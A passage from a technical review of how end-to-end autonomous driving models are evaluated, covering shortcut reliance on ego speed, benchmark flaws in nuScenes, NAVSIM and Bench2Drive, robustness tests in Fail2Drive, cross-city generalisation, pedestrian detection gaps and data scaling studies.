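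AdaptiveAD has two branches. One interprets the scene without data on the car's own motion (ego status), and the other plans mainly from that data. A further module combines their proposals. AdaptiveAD's average error was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.61 for its developers' reimplementation of VAD. VAD's error rose to 0.91 metres on turns alone. On a separate collection of turning scenes, VAD averaged 0.92 metres and AdaptiveAD 0.63.

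They then gave both models false speeds, on nuScenes and also in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator.

| Speed reading | VAD, nuScenes error | AdaptiveAD, nuScenes error | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.8 | 29.9 |
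| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |

Tang and colleagues describe AdaptiveAD as markedly more resilient, but the nuScenes results only modestly support this. Halving the speed reading made both models' errors about five times as large. The closed-loop results support the claim somewhat better. Setting the reading to zero lowered VAD's driving score by 67% and AdaptiveAD's by 60%, so the new design reduced the dependence on speed without removing it.

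The table also shows a problem with L2 error. On nuScenes, VAD's error was about the same whether the speed reading was too low or too high. In Bench2Drive, the low reading reduced its score by 7% and the high reading by about half. L2 error measures distance from the human path, so it doesn't reflect that driving too fast is usually more dangerous than driving too slowly.

### Testing on streets from the training data

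Even a model that relies on its cameras may be using them to recognise a place it has seen before. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examines this problem in online mapping, where a network draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensor readings. The nuScenes recordings cover only about five square kilometres, and the cars often drove the same streets more than once. The dataset's creators split the data by drive rather than by place, so 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, the figures are 45% and 42%.

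Lilja and colleagues re-split both datasets so that training and test streets did not overlap, keeping the same cities and a similar mix of neighbourhoods, and retrained the mapping networks. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a line as correct if it lies close enough to the real one. The score for the camera version of MapTRv2 fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes, but only from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2, which suggests that the model learned more about roads in general from the larger and more varied dataset.

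MapTR, an earlier version, drew a side road that none of its cameras captured and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. When it was trained on streets separate from the test streets, it could draw neither. The original model had apparently recognised the place and reproduced a map memorised during training.

Adding more frames from the same drives made the distortion worse. With four times as many frames, MapTRv2 gained up to 24.9 points on the original nuScenes division but at most 0.7 when the training and test streets were separate.

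The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so researchers could still use the original test to compare them. These experiments measured maps, so they do not show how much the overlap improves planned paths. But UniAD and VAD also learn to draw maps from nuScenes, so some of their advantage at the road edge may come from memorizing the streets.

### NAVSIM: scoring what the path would lead to

Dauner and colleagues designed NAVSIM to keep real camera images while dropping the requirement to match the human path. The model plans once, for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

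no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The second is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The progress term is the car's progress as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, and the time-to-collision term is 0 if the car comes too close to a crash. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.92, even if the human driver took another path, but it would score 0 if one wheel left the road.

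Test scores depend on the choice of scenes as much as on the scoring formula. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, while the human drivers scored 91%. Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which this car scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. The car's score then fell to 22%. They also took the navigation command from the road map so that it would not reveal the human's path.

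On the resulting test set, a network with ego status but no cameras scored 65.6, while four models with sensors scored between 83.4 and 84.0. One of these, TransFuser, scored only about two points lower without speed and acceleration as inputs. Scores on NAVSIM therefore depend on sensor input much more than scores on nuScenes do, although a network can still earn about two thirds of the points without it.

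The best camera models have since come close to the human score of 94.8. *Driving on Registers* (January 2026) reported 94.6 for its model, DrivoR, which was trained with extra simulated data. The close scores do not mean that DrivoR drives as well as a person. It made more progress than the human drivers (91.6 against 87.5) but lost some points for collisions, while they lost none. The humans also had an advantage on safety because the filter had removed the scenes where they scored badly.

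NAVSIM's first version also does not account for traffic lights or stop signs, gives little weight to what is behind the car, and does not test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as an open-loop test with better measures.

NAVSIM v2 adds traffic lights, lane keeping and direction of travel to the score, along with a limited test of recovery. For the recovery test, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reconstructed recorded streets in 3D and generated camera views from positions the car might reach four seconds later, up to two metres to either side of the human's path. The model plans first from the real images, then from these artificial ones. The artificial views nearest to where its first plan ended count most. The final score multiplies the results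 of the two stages, so a model that drifts and cannot recover loses points.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with results in a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. L2 error had almost no correlation with those results. But Cao and colleagues used privileged planners, which don't take camera images as input, so the comparison did not test whether the artificial images affect camera models in the same way as real ones.

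### Bench2Drive: letting the model drive

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes through CARLA's simulated towns. According to *iPad* (2025), each route contains one dangerous situation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the driving score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes after running a red light and hitting another car scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 42. The success rate counts only routes completed without infractions.

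*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from the different tests. Among seven models, L2 error did not predict the driving score. UniAD had the smallest error (0.73 metres) but the second-lowest driving score (37.7), while Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score (65.9) with an error of 0.92 metres. NAVSIM scores were much better predictors. Among eight models, a small sample, the NAVSIM ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive ranking.

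SafeDrive was the main exception, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say it fell because it drives too cautiously, which Bench2Drive penalises. This explanation fits their own data poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the models that overtook it on Bench2Drive. The version of the Bench2Drive rules used in this comparison also leaves slow driving out of the driving score.

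Even a closed-loop score can credit a model for steering that came from the controller. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examined the controller that converts a planned path into steering in Bench2Drive. In some situations, the default controller steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's path in more than half of all frames. With this feature turned off, UniAD's driving score on a standard set of ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's driving score stayed at about 52. A car that steered along the route at a constant 5 metres per second, without using its sensors, scored 48.6.

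The route points were also much farther away in the test than in training, typically 65 metres instead of five for UniAD. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. Only these two of the study's eight models used the default controller, so the steering fault does not affect the other models' scores.

Bench2Drive's comfort score was misleading too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it mostly measured how long a car stood still, as the two had a correlation of 0.97. VAD, which was stationary 48% of the time, had the best comfort score of all eight models.

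Strong models now score near the top of the main scale. In the same study's runs on all 220 routes, TFv6, the model developed for LEAD, had a driving score of 94.5 and a success rate of 86%, compared with 96.6 and 91% for the rule-based expert PDM-Lite. With the corrections, VAD scored 46.2 and UniAD 37.6. Settings outside the network can also change the results. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one trained model's success rate fell from 49% to 40% when the controller chose the highest speed rated as safe instead of the middle one.

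TFv6 scores far higher than a car could by following the route blindly, so it must be responding to much of what its sensors detect. It may still respond to the wrong features of a scene, as PlanT 2.0 did when researchers moved the roadworks. Fail2Drive, a newer CARLA benchmark, changes familiar scenes to test for such failures.

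## How far does performance fall in unfamiliar scenes and cities?

In the PlanT 2.0 study, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz edited scenes and inspected the path the planner proposed, but did not let it drive on. They have since built a closed-loop test on this idea, *Fail2Drive* (2026), in which they changed one feature of a CARLA scene at a time and measured how much worse seven learned drivers did.

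### One change at a time

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes through a simulated town that is reserved for validation in CARLA. The routes average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair follow the same road with the same traffic, but one has a standard CARLA situation (or just an open road) and the other has a changed version of it. For example, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car on one route and a deer does on the other. If a model reliably stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, the change from pedestrian to deer must have caused the failure.

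The researchers record the driving score and the success rate, as in Bench2Drive, and combine them into a harmonic mean:

2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

SimLingo, for instance, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the changed routes, giving a harmonic mean of 62.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure and is zero if either figure is zero. A result of zero means the car completed no route without an infraction, even if it drove part of the way.

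The researchers sort the 17 classes of changes into four groups. The last column below shows the average relative change in the harmonic mean for the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes.

| What the car should do | Examples of the change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on as normal | Roadworks beside the road, a crowd on the pavement, a picture of a child on a bus stop | −4.4% |
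| Slow down or stop | An animal crossing, a partly covered stop sign, a braking car without brake lights | −7.2% |
| Steer around something | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks with parts missing, unfamiliar objects in the lane | −33.6% |
| Do something new | Wait at a fully blocked road, stay behind people walking in the lane | −53.6% |

Of the seven learned drivers, TCP, UniAD and HiP-AD plan from cameras, and TransFuser++ adds lidar. SimLingo and ORION also use cameras but build on a vision-language model, which is pretrained on images and text and can describe scenes and answer questions about them. PlanT 2.0 and the rule-based expert in the last row are privileged planners.

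| Driver | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, changed | Relative change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
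| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

On average, the learned drivers lost 22.8% of their success rate and 16.3% of their harmonic mean. Both are relative losses, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% loss. SimLingo and TransFuser++ performed equally well on familiar routes, but SimLingo lost more when the scenes changed, so its pretraining on images and text did not prevent the loss.

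ORION had the smallest loss of the seven, but it failed nearly half of the familiar routes, so its score had less room to fall. On routes where it had to steer around something, its score was 47.9% higher in the changed version than in the familiar one, which suggests that the standard obstacles were already too hard for it. The relative loss also doesn't measure any trouble a model has with both routes in a pair. ORION's driving score fell from 77.8 on Bench2Drive to 53.0 on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, but dropped only another 1.8 points when the scenes changed.

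Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new situations, so its result is not evidence that written rules handle unfamiliar situations well. Its score does show that a car can complete nearly all of the routes.

### A wall, a warning sign and a group of walkers

In one type of change, a large wall blocks the road, and four times out of five it shows a full-size photograph of a road. The car should stop and wait until the wall disappears after 60 seconds. All four of the stronger models fell from scores of about 100 on the open road to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it.

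The photograph cannot fully explain the failures, because PlanT 2.0 receives no images and TransFuser++ has lidar, which detects a solid surface whatever is printed on it. Models also failed when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road instead, with PlanT 2.0 losing 69.5% of its score and TransFuser++ losing 26.7%. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking its path and still planned to continue at full speed. The obstacles in CARLA's standard scenarios always leave a way past, so the training data contained no examples of stopping in front of one and waiting.

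Roadworks exposed a different shortcut in each model. TransFuser++ scored only 33.2 at the standard site and zero once the researchers removed the main warning sign. The same change lowered SimLingo's score less, from 75.7 to 56.1. SimLingo has no lidar, so Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the complete site's lidar pattern. PlanT 2.0 again ignored the large sign once the cones were gone, and its score fell from 100 to zero. It also swerved around a lone mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because cones usually stand in that position.

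With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the four models scored between 11.4 and 22.8, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible. None behaved as if it had learned that a car cannot pass through a solid object. A driver who understood this would avoid the obstacles without needing the usual sign or cones. Unfamiliar graphics are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, because many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's usual ones.

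In another scenario, people walk along the lane, and the car should slow down and stay behind them or overtake safely. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of runs. It slowed down but kept too little distance to stop when the pedestrians paused. Its response to a slow vehicle did not carry over to people on foot. The text it produced also often described a car or cyclist that was not there, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the language of the training data.

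The models coped much better when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked different. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD tended to detect deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, and to miss pigs and crocodiles. The Shanghai group's ostrich might well be mistaken for a pedestrian, therefore, and the car would stop for the wrong reason. Covering parts of stop signs had no effect on three of the four models. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%, but mostly because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

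Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these results transfer directly to real roads, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness in the real world. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a car trained on real streets might fail in CARLA because of the graphics. The models tested here learned from a simulator with a small stock of objects, and more varied roadworks might have taught them what all roadworks have in common. The results are therefore strong evidence that these models overfitted to CARLA but weaker evidence about learned driving in general. The figures for single classes are also rough, because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes. That leaves about six pairs per class, which each model drove three times.

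### From Boston to Singapore

Recordings of real streets avoid artificial graphics, but they give researchers less control. With nuScenes, researchers can train a model on data from Boston and test it on data from Singapore, or the reverse, but several things change at once. Buildings, plants and light look different, lanes and junctions have different shapes, and traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore. People may also drive and walk differently.

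In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, on the Boston recordings alone. Its average L2 error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%, but the Boston figure reflects so few collisions that the ratio means little. These results are open-loop, so they do not show how much worse the car would drive.

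Part of the increase could arise because human driving in Singapore is harder to predict, even for a model trained there. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) partly checked this in *RoCA* by training models in one city, testing them in the other, and testing them again after further training on the new city's recordings.

| Model and direction | L2 error before | L2 error after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
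|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.90 m | 0.54 m | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.01 m | 0.67 m | 0.24% | 0.12% |
| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.25 m | 1.19 m | 0.43% | 0.26% |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.16 m | 1.11 m | 0.22% | 0.19% |

Training on local recordings cut SparseDrive's error in Singapore by 40% but VAD's by only 4%, though VAD's collision rate there fell by more than a third. How much performance falls in a new city therefore depends on the model and the measure. It may also depend on the test set-up, because SparseDrive's error across the whole of Singapore was lower in this study than in any of the three districts Fang and colleagues tested.

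Further training on a random 5% of the Singapore recordings reduced SparseDrive's error only from 0.90 to 0.89 metres, and 15% reduced it to 0.82. Yasarla and colleagues' method, RoCA, adds a learned collection of typical situations, each linked to a path that a human drove. It compares a new scene with this collection to predict a path and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. With RoCA, SparseDrive's error was 0.79 metres before any training on Singapore data, and 0.67 metres after training on the 5% of recordings where RoCA was least certain.

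### Looks, lanes and the side of the road

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating appearance from other differences between cities. For their benchmark, the researchers train models in Singapore and test them in Boston on object detection, mapping the surroundings and path planning. They also built a generator that uses the road layout and object positions from a Singapore recording to produce camera images in the style of Boston. A model can then train on streets that look like Boston but keep Singapore's lanes, junctions and left-hand traffic.

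| Training data | Detection (higher is better) | Mapping (higher is better) | L2 error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.87 m | 0.37% |
| Singapore | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.05 m | 0.44% |
| Singapore, plus Boston-style images | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.98 m | 0.35% |

Leaving Boston out of the training data lowered the detection score by 38% and the mapping score by 43%, and raised the planner's L2 error by 20%. These figures exaggerate the effect of the city, because the models trained on both cities had more than twice as much data. Those models had probably also been trained on many of the test streets, since the training and test areas of nuScenes overlap so much. The planner, UniAD, may have declined less than the other two models because its released version can use the car's own motion.

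The Boston-style images recovered 46% of the loss in detection but only 23% of the loss in mapping. Some of that gain came from having more images, since generated Singapore-style images also helped a little, raising detection to 11.2 and mapping to 46.1. Appearance therefore seems to account for a good part of the loss in detection and a smaller part of the loss in mapping. The planning results are less clear. The Boston-style images lowered the collision rate to 0.350%, below that of the model trained on both cities, but a simpler image-enhancement method lowered it to 0.353%.

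Artificial weather isolates the effect of appearance more cleanly, because the streets and traffic stay the same. Fang and colleagues added heavy fog to the nuScenes images and found that UniAD's L2 error rose only from 0.94 to 1.03 metres and its collision rate from 0.29% to 0.32%. Snow raised the error to 1.18 metres and the collision rate to 0.97%, more than triple the original rate, so the harm from a change in appearance depends on what it hides.

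Moving to a city where traffic keeps to the other side of the road causes serious errors in some driving policies but barely affects others. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and collided head-on with an oncoming vehicle. *TerraZero* (2026) tested a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation. After training only on American maps, it scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. The researchers attribute this partly to a reward for progress along whatever lane the car was in, which can teach a policy to follow the lane's direction without learning a fixed habit of keeping right.

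### German streets

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that removes two of these changes. It tested planners that receive object positions and a map instead of camera images, so the appearance of the streets could not affect them. The planners had trained on nuPlan, a dataset from several American cities and Singapore. The new scenes came from San Francisco and four German cities, where traffic keeps to the right, as in most of the training data.

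The researchers converted drone recordings into 1,182 closed-loop scenes, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than is usual in nuPlan. In each scene, a planner took over one of the recorded cars. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort. For the results in the table, all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Driver | How it works | nuPlan test | All new scenes | San Francisco only |
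|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 94.0 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 59.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 40.3 |

On the nuPlan test, four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other. In the new scenes, the imitation planners lost around 60% of their scores, and Diffusion Planner lost 76% in Munich. PDM-Closed, which does not learn from data, also lost nearly half of its score, so learned planners are not the only ones that do badly in a new city. The planners also failed in different ways. PDM-Closed was at fault in a collision in 11% of scenes and covered only half the distance the human driver did, whereas Diffusion Planner caused collisions in 21%.

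CaRL's performance fell 23%. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that practice in simulation taught it to recover from unusual positions, but also note that its reward closely matches the benchmark's score. An imitation planner learns to drive like the recorded humans, which is a slightly different goal from scoring well on the benchmark.

The results do not show that German driving habits caused the losses. Diffusion Planner and PlanTF scored about as badly in San Francisco as they did overall, although both were trained mostly on American traffic. The crowded streets or the conversion from drone recordings could explain the losses. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated the effects of road layout, crowding and local habits.

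Scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. When the other vehicles followed a simple rule that let them react to the car, PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 and CaRL's fell slightly to 70.3. Recorded vehicles cannot make room for a planner that departs from what the original driver did, so the scores with recorded traffic may be too low for some planners.

The usual nuPlan scoring rules also worked poorly on the new streets. The recorded human drivers scored only about 65 because the rules treated safe manoeuvres in tight spaces as violations. Canevaro and colleagues therefore loosened several limits. For example, they allowed a car to stray up to 3 metres from the drivable area instead of 0.3, and accepted a gap of 0.5 seconds before a possible collision instead of one second. The planners scored low even under these looser limits.

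A second part of the benchmark keeps the familiar nuPlan scenes but interferes with the controls, so the car does not exactly follow the planner's commands. The interference is either a jitter that changes at random from moment to moment or a drift that lasts about half a second, somewhat like a gust of wind. At the strongest setting, PlanTF's score fell from 84.3 to 52.0 with jitter and to 42.7 with drift, although the drift was typically about half as large at any one moment. CaRL stayed above 87 in both cases. The imitation planners had trained on some artificially disturbed positions, but evidently not enough to stop errors from compounding.

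### Adjusting the network on the way

Fang and colleagues tried to repair such losses during the drive itself. Their method is a form of test-time adaptation, which means that the network continues to adjust some of its weights in use, without new labels. At each moment, it goes through four steps:

1. Measure how unsure the network is about what it detects. If it assigns a probability *q* to an object, the uncertainty is −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*). This is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.20 when *q* is 0.95.
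2. Take the position that the network recently predicted for the present moment, and measure its squared distance from the car's actual position.
3. Adjust a small set of weights to reduce the sum of these two quantities. In UniAD, the set contains about 30,000 of 132 million weights.
4. Keep the new weights close to a running average of earlier ones, and undo the adjustment if it does not improve the prediction from step 2.

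The second step is included because a network can become more certain of something false. For example, if fog makes a van look like open road, reducing uncertainty alone might strengthen the mistake.

The table shows the results for the version of SparseDrive that had trained only in Boston.

| Test area | L2 error before | L2 error after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
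| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation removed between 10% and 36% of the extra L2 error relative to Boston. However, the method had help in this test that it would lack on the road. A human drives in the nuScenes recordings, so step 2 compares the network's earlier plan with what a competent driver then did. If the network were driving, the car would follow the network's own plan and end up roughly where predicted, so the comparison would reveal little about whether the plan was good.

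Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test on ten Bench2Drive routes, with heavy noise added to the camera images. Adaptation raised the driving score of all five models they tried. SimLingo's score, for example, rose from 68.6 to 74.2, compared with 89.0 on clean images. Where they had tried several configurations, they reported the best one, which favours the method. The test also used familiar kinds of streets with bad images, so it doesn't show whether adaptation helps with new road layouts or new kinds of behaviour.

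The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position. With typical GPS errors of one metre, small heading errors and some motion blur, it recovered 57.5% of UniAD's lost L2 accuracy. With GPS errors of two metres and larger heading errors, it recovered only 3.9%.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Even on familiar streets, pedestrian detectors that perform well on average can perform poorly for some groups of people. Xinyue Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, which they labelled by age and gender. The proportion of pedestrians missed was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The overall gap between women and men was only 1.19%, but at night the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men.

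The gap by skin tone was 0.44%, measured on a single American dataset because the European ones contained too few dark-skinned pedestrians for a comparison. The researchers labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view, so the result may not hold for those who are far away or partly hidden.

Children may be harder to detect because they are small. At the same distance, a child covers fewer pixels than an adult. The remedy depends on the cause, since more pictures of children would help if the detector had seen too few of them, whereas sharper cameras might help more if size were the problem. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a more recent study of eight detectors, therefore examines how pedestrian size affects the gaps between groups, and also looks at pose and how much of the person is hidden.

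The same study cites earlier evidence that detectors miss pedestrians with darker skin more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found a less consistent pattern. Its detector was better at finding people with lighter skin in well-lit scenes, but in a filtered set of images it did better with darker skin on every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The evidence that detectors miss children is firmer than the evidence on skin tone, where the size of any gap seems to depend on the detector, the lighting and the choice of images.

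A car that detects all pedestrians equally well can still yield to some more readily than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests language models on the decision to yield and reports that they can reproduce human drivers' biases.

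## Does more data or simulated practice close the gap?

Most of the models that failed in those tests were trained on small datasets such as nuScenes, which contains about 15 hours of driving. Defenders of data-driven driving can argue that small datasets produce bias and overfitting, and that car companies have thousands of times more data. Researchers at NVIDIA, Li Auto, Waymo and Mercedes-Benz have found that more training data brings a model's planned path closer to the human one, but their studies disagree on how much this improves the driving.

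### What 8,192 hours bought

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained the same end-to-end model on ten amounts of driving data, doubling from 16 hours to 8,192. NVIDIA recorded the data in more than ten countries, and the researchers kept the training and test areas separate so that the model could not score well by recognising streets. The model received a front camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed and acceleration, and predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The main measure was the final error, the distance between the last predicted point and the human driver's position.

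With all 8,192 hours, the final error was 0.91 metres. Naumann and colleagues rescaled the errors so that the largest was 1, and fitted the curve

y = 0.543 + 1.358*x*^(−0.396)

where *x* is the number of hours. The first term is a floor that no amount of data can lower. The second is a power law, which means that each doubling of *x* shrinks it by the same fraction, here 24%.

At 8,192 hours, the second term is 0.0383 and y is 0.5813. Lowering y by 1%, to 0.5755, means lowering the second term to 0.0325. Solving for *x* gives

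*x* = (0.0325 / 1.358)^(−1/0.396) ≈ 12,400

or about 4,200 more hours. The same calculation for larger gains gives the following figures. They differ slightly from the published ones, presumably because of rounding in the coefficients.

| Further gain | Share of the second term it removes | Extra hours, calculated | Extra hours, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 3% | 46% | 29,800 | 29,000 |
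| 5% | 76% | 289,000 | 273,000 |

The data requirement rises so steeply because more data cannot remove 93% of the remaining error. Even unlimited data could lower the error by only another 6.6%.

These forecasts may be too optimistic. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would need about 4,800 hours to reach an accuracy that took 8,192. However, the floor also depends on the network, and part of the apparent data limit came from the network's small size. With a larger image encoder, which raised the total from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters, the model reached the same final error with about 3,000 hours, or 63% less data. For lane changes, it needed 78% less data.

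More data helped less in closed-loop tests. Naumann and colleagues ran their models in NVIDIA's driving simulator, on two highway routes with little traffic, and measured how far the car went before it left the drivable area. The distance rose with training data up to 256 hours and then levelled off at about 1 km, while the open-loop error kept falling. Neither a larger planner nor training images altered to resemble the simulator helped. A shortage of relevant examples probably wasn't the cause, because the routes mainly tested lane keeping, which made up 92% of the recordings. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to compounding error, which more recordings of competent driving do little to prevent.

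In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar split with data from the carmaker Li Auto. They trained models on up to 4 million short demonstrations, about 30,000 hours in all. Open-loop error followed a power law in which ten times the data lowered the error by about 35%. In closed-loop tests on 100 scenes reconstructed from recordings, navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly, which they attributed to causal confusion and to a training objective that contains no rules.

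More data also brings diminishing returns in perception. *STELLAR* (2026) reports that more data always improved its 3D perception models, but by less and less. It attributes the shrinking gains to imperfect automatic labels and to repetition in driving data, even between separate drives.

### Waymo's falling failure count

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the data-driven side. The researchers, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, used 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers. Their models receive road lines, traffic-light states and the positions of road users instead of camera images. The models predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, choosing each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word.

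The researchers trained 84 models at seven levels of computation to find the best balance of model size and data at each. The best model size grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44, where *C* is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

In the closed-loop test, the models were given a route to follow and drove in simulated scenes lasting 30 seconds. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths and chose one that was close to the rest, with some preference for progress. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As training computation increased, the number of failures fell towards a constant, following a power law.

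Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they varied computation by only a little over a hundredfold, which is too narrow a range to establish a law for driving performance. They also count both crashes and driving much slower than the human as failures, so the failure count reflects driving style as well as safety. Still, better imitation led to better closed-loop driving by this measure, with no sign of the early plateau that Naumann and colleagues found.

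They also looked for a cheaper source of examples. A car's sensors record the vehicles around it as well as its own movements, so they trained models on the other road users alone and tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations. However, all of the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so the observed traffic was always near a Waymo vehicle.

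### When the average of two good paths is a bad one

Suppose an expert passes an obstacle two metres to the left half of the time and two metres to the right the other half. A network that outputs a single path and is trained on squared error minimises that error by predicting the average, which runs straight into the obstacle. More examples of the same choice only bring its prediction closer to that average.

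A diffusion planner can avoid this. During training, engineers add random noise to the expert's path, and the network learns to remove it. When driving, the planner starts with noise and turns it into a path in several steps, guided by the scene. The result is one plausible path, either to the left or to the right.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a single-path planner with a diffusion planner in CARLA. Both used the same camera network and were trained on five datasets, each about twice the size of the one before. On Bench2Drive, both completed more routes with every doubling. The single-path planner was slightly better with little data, but its gains shrank after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset.

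Holtz and colleagues' final diffusion model, BevAD, had a success rate of 72.7%, compared with 55.3% for a version trained on fewer scenes. With the extra data, it also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. But a design change produced a larger gain without new data. The planner had been reading a bird's-eye grid of 10,000 cells. Dropping the outer edges and merging the rest into 375 larger patches raised an earlier, single-path version's success rate from 36.4% to 57.4%. The researchers suspect the fine grid had let the planner tie its actions to irrelevant landmarks. The open-loop error hardly changed (1.45 metres before, 1.43 after), so that test would not have shown the improvement.

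BevAD still ran red lights in 19% of its failed runs, in one case after waiting for pedestrians to cross, which suggests that the extra data did not eliminate causal confusion. It learned from PDM-Lite rather than from people. Human driving is more varied, which might favour diffusion further or make the task harder for both planners.

### Why the studies disagree

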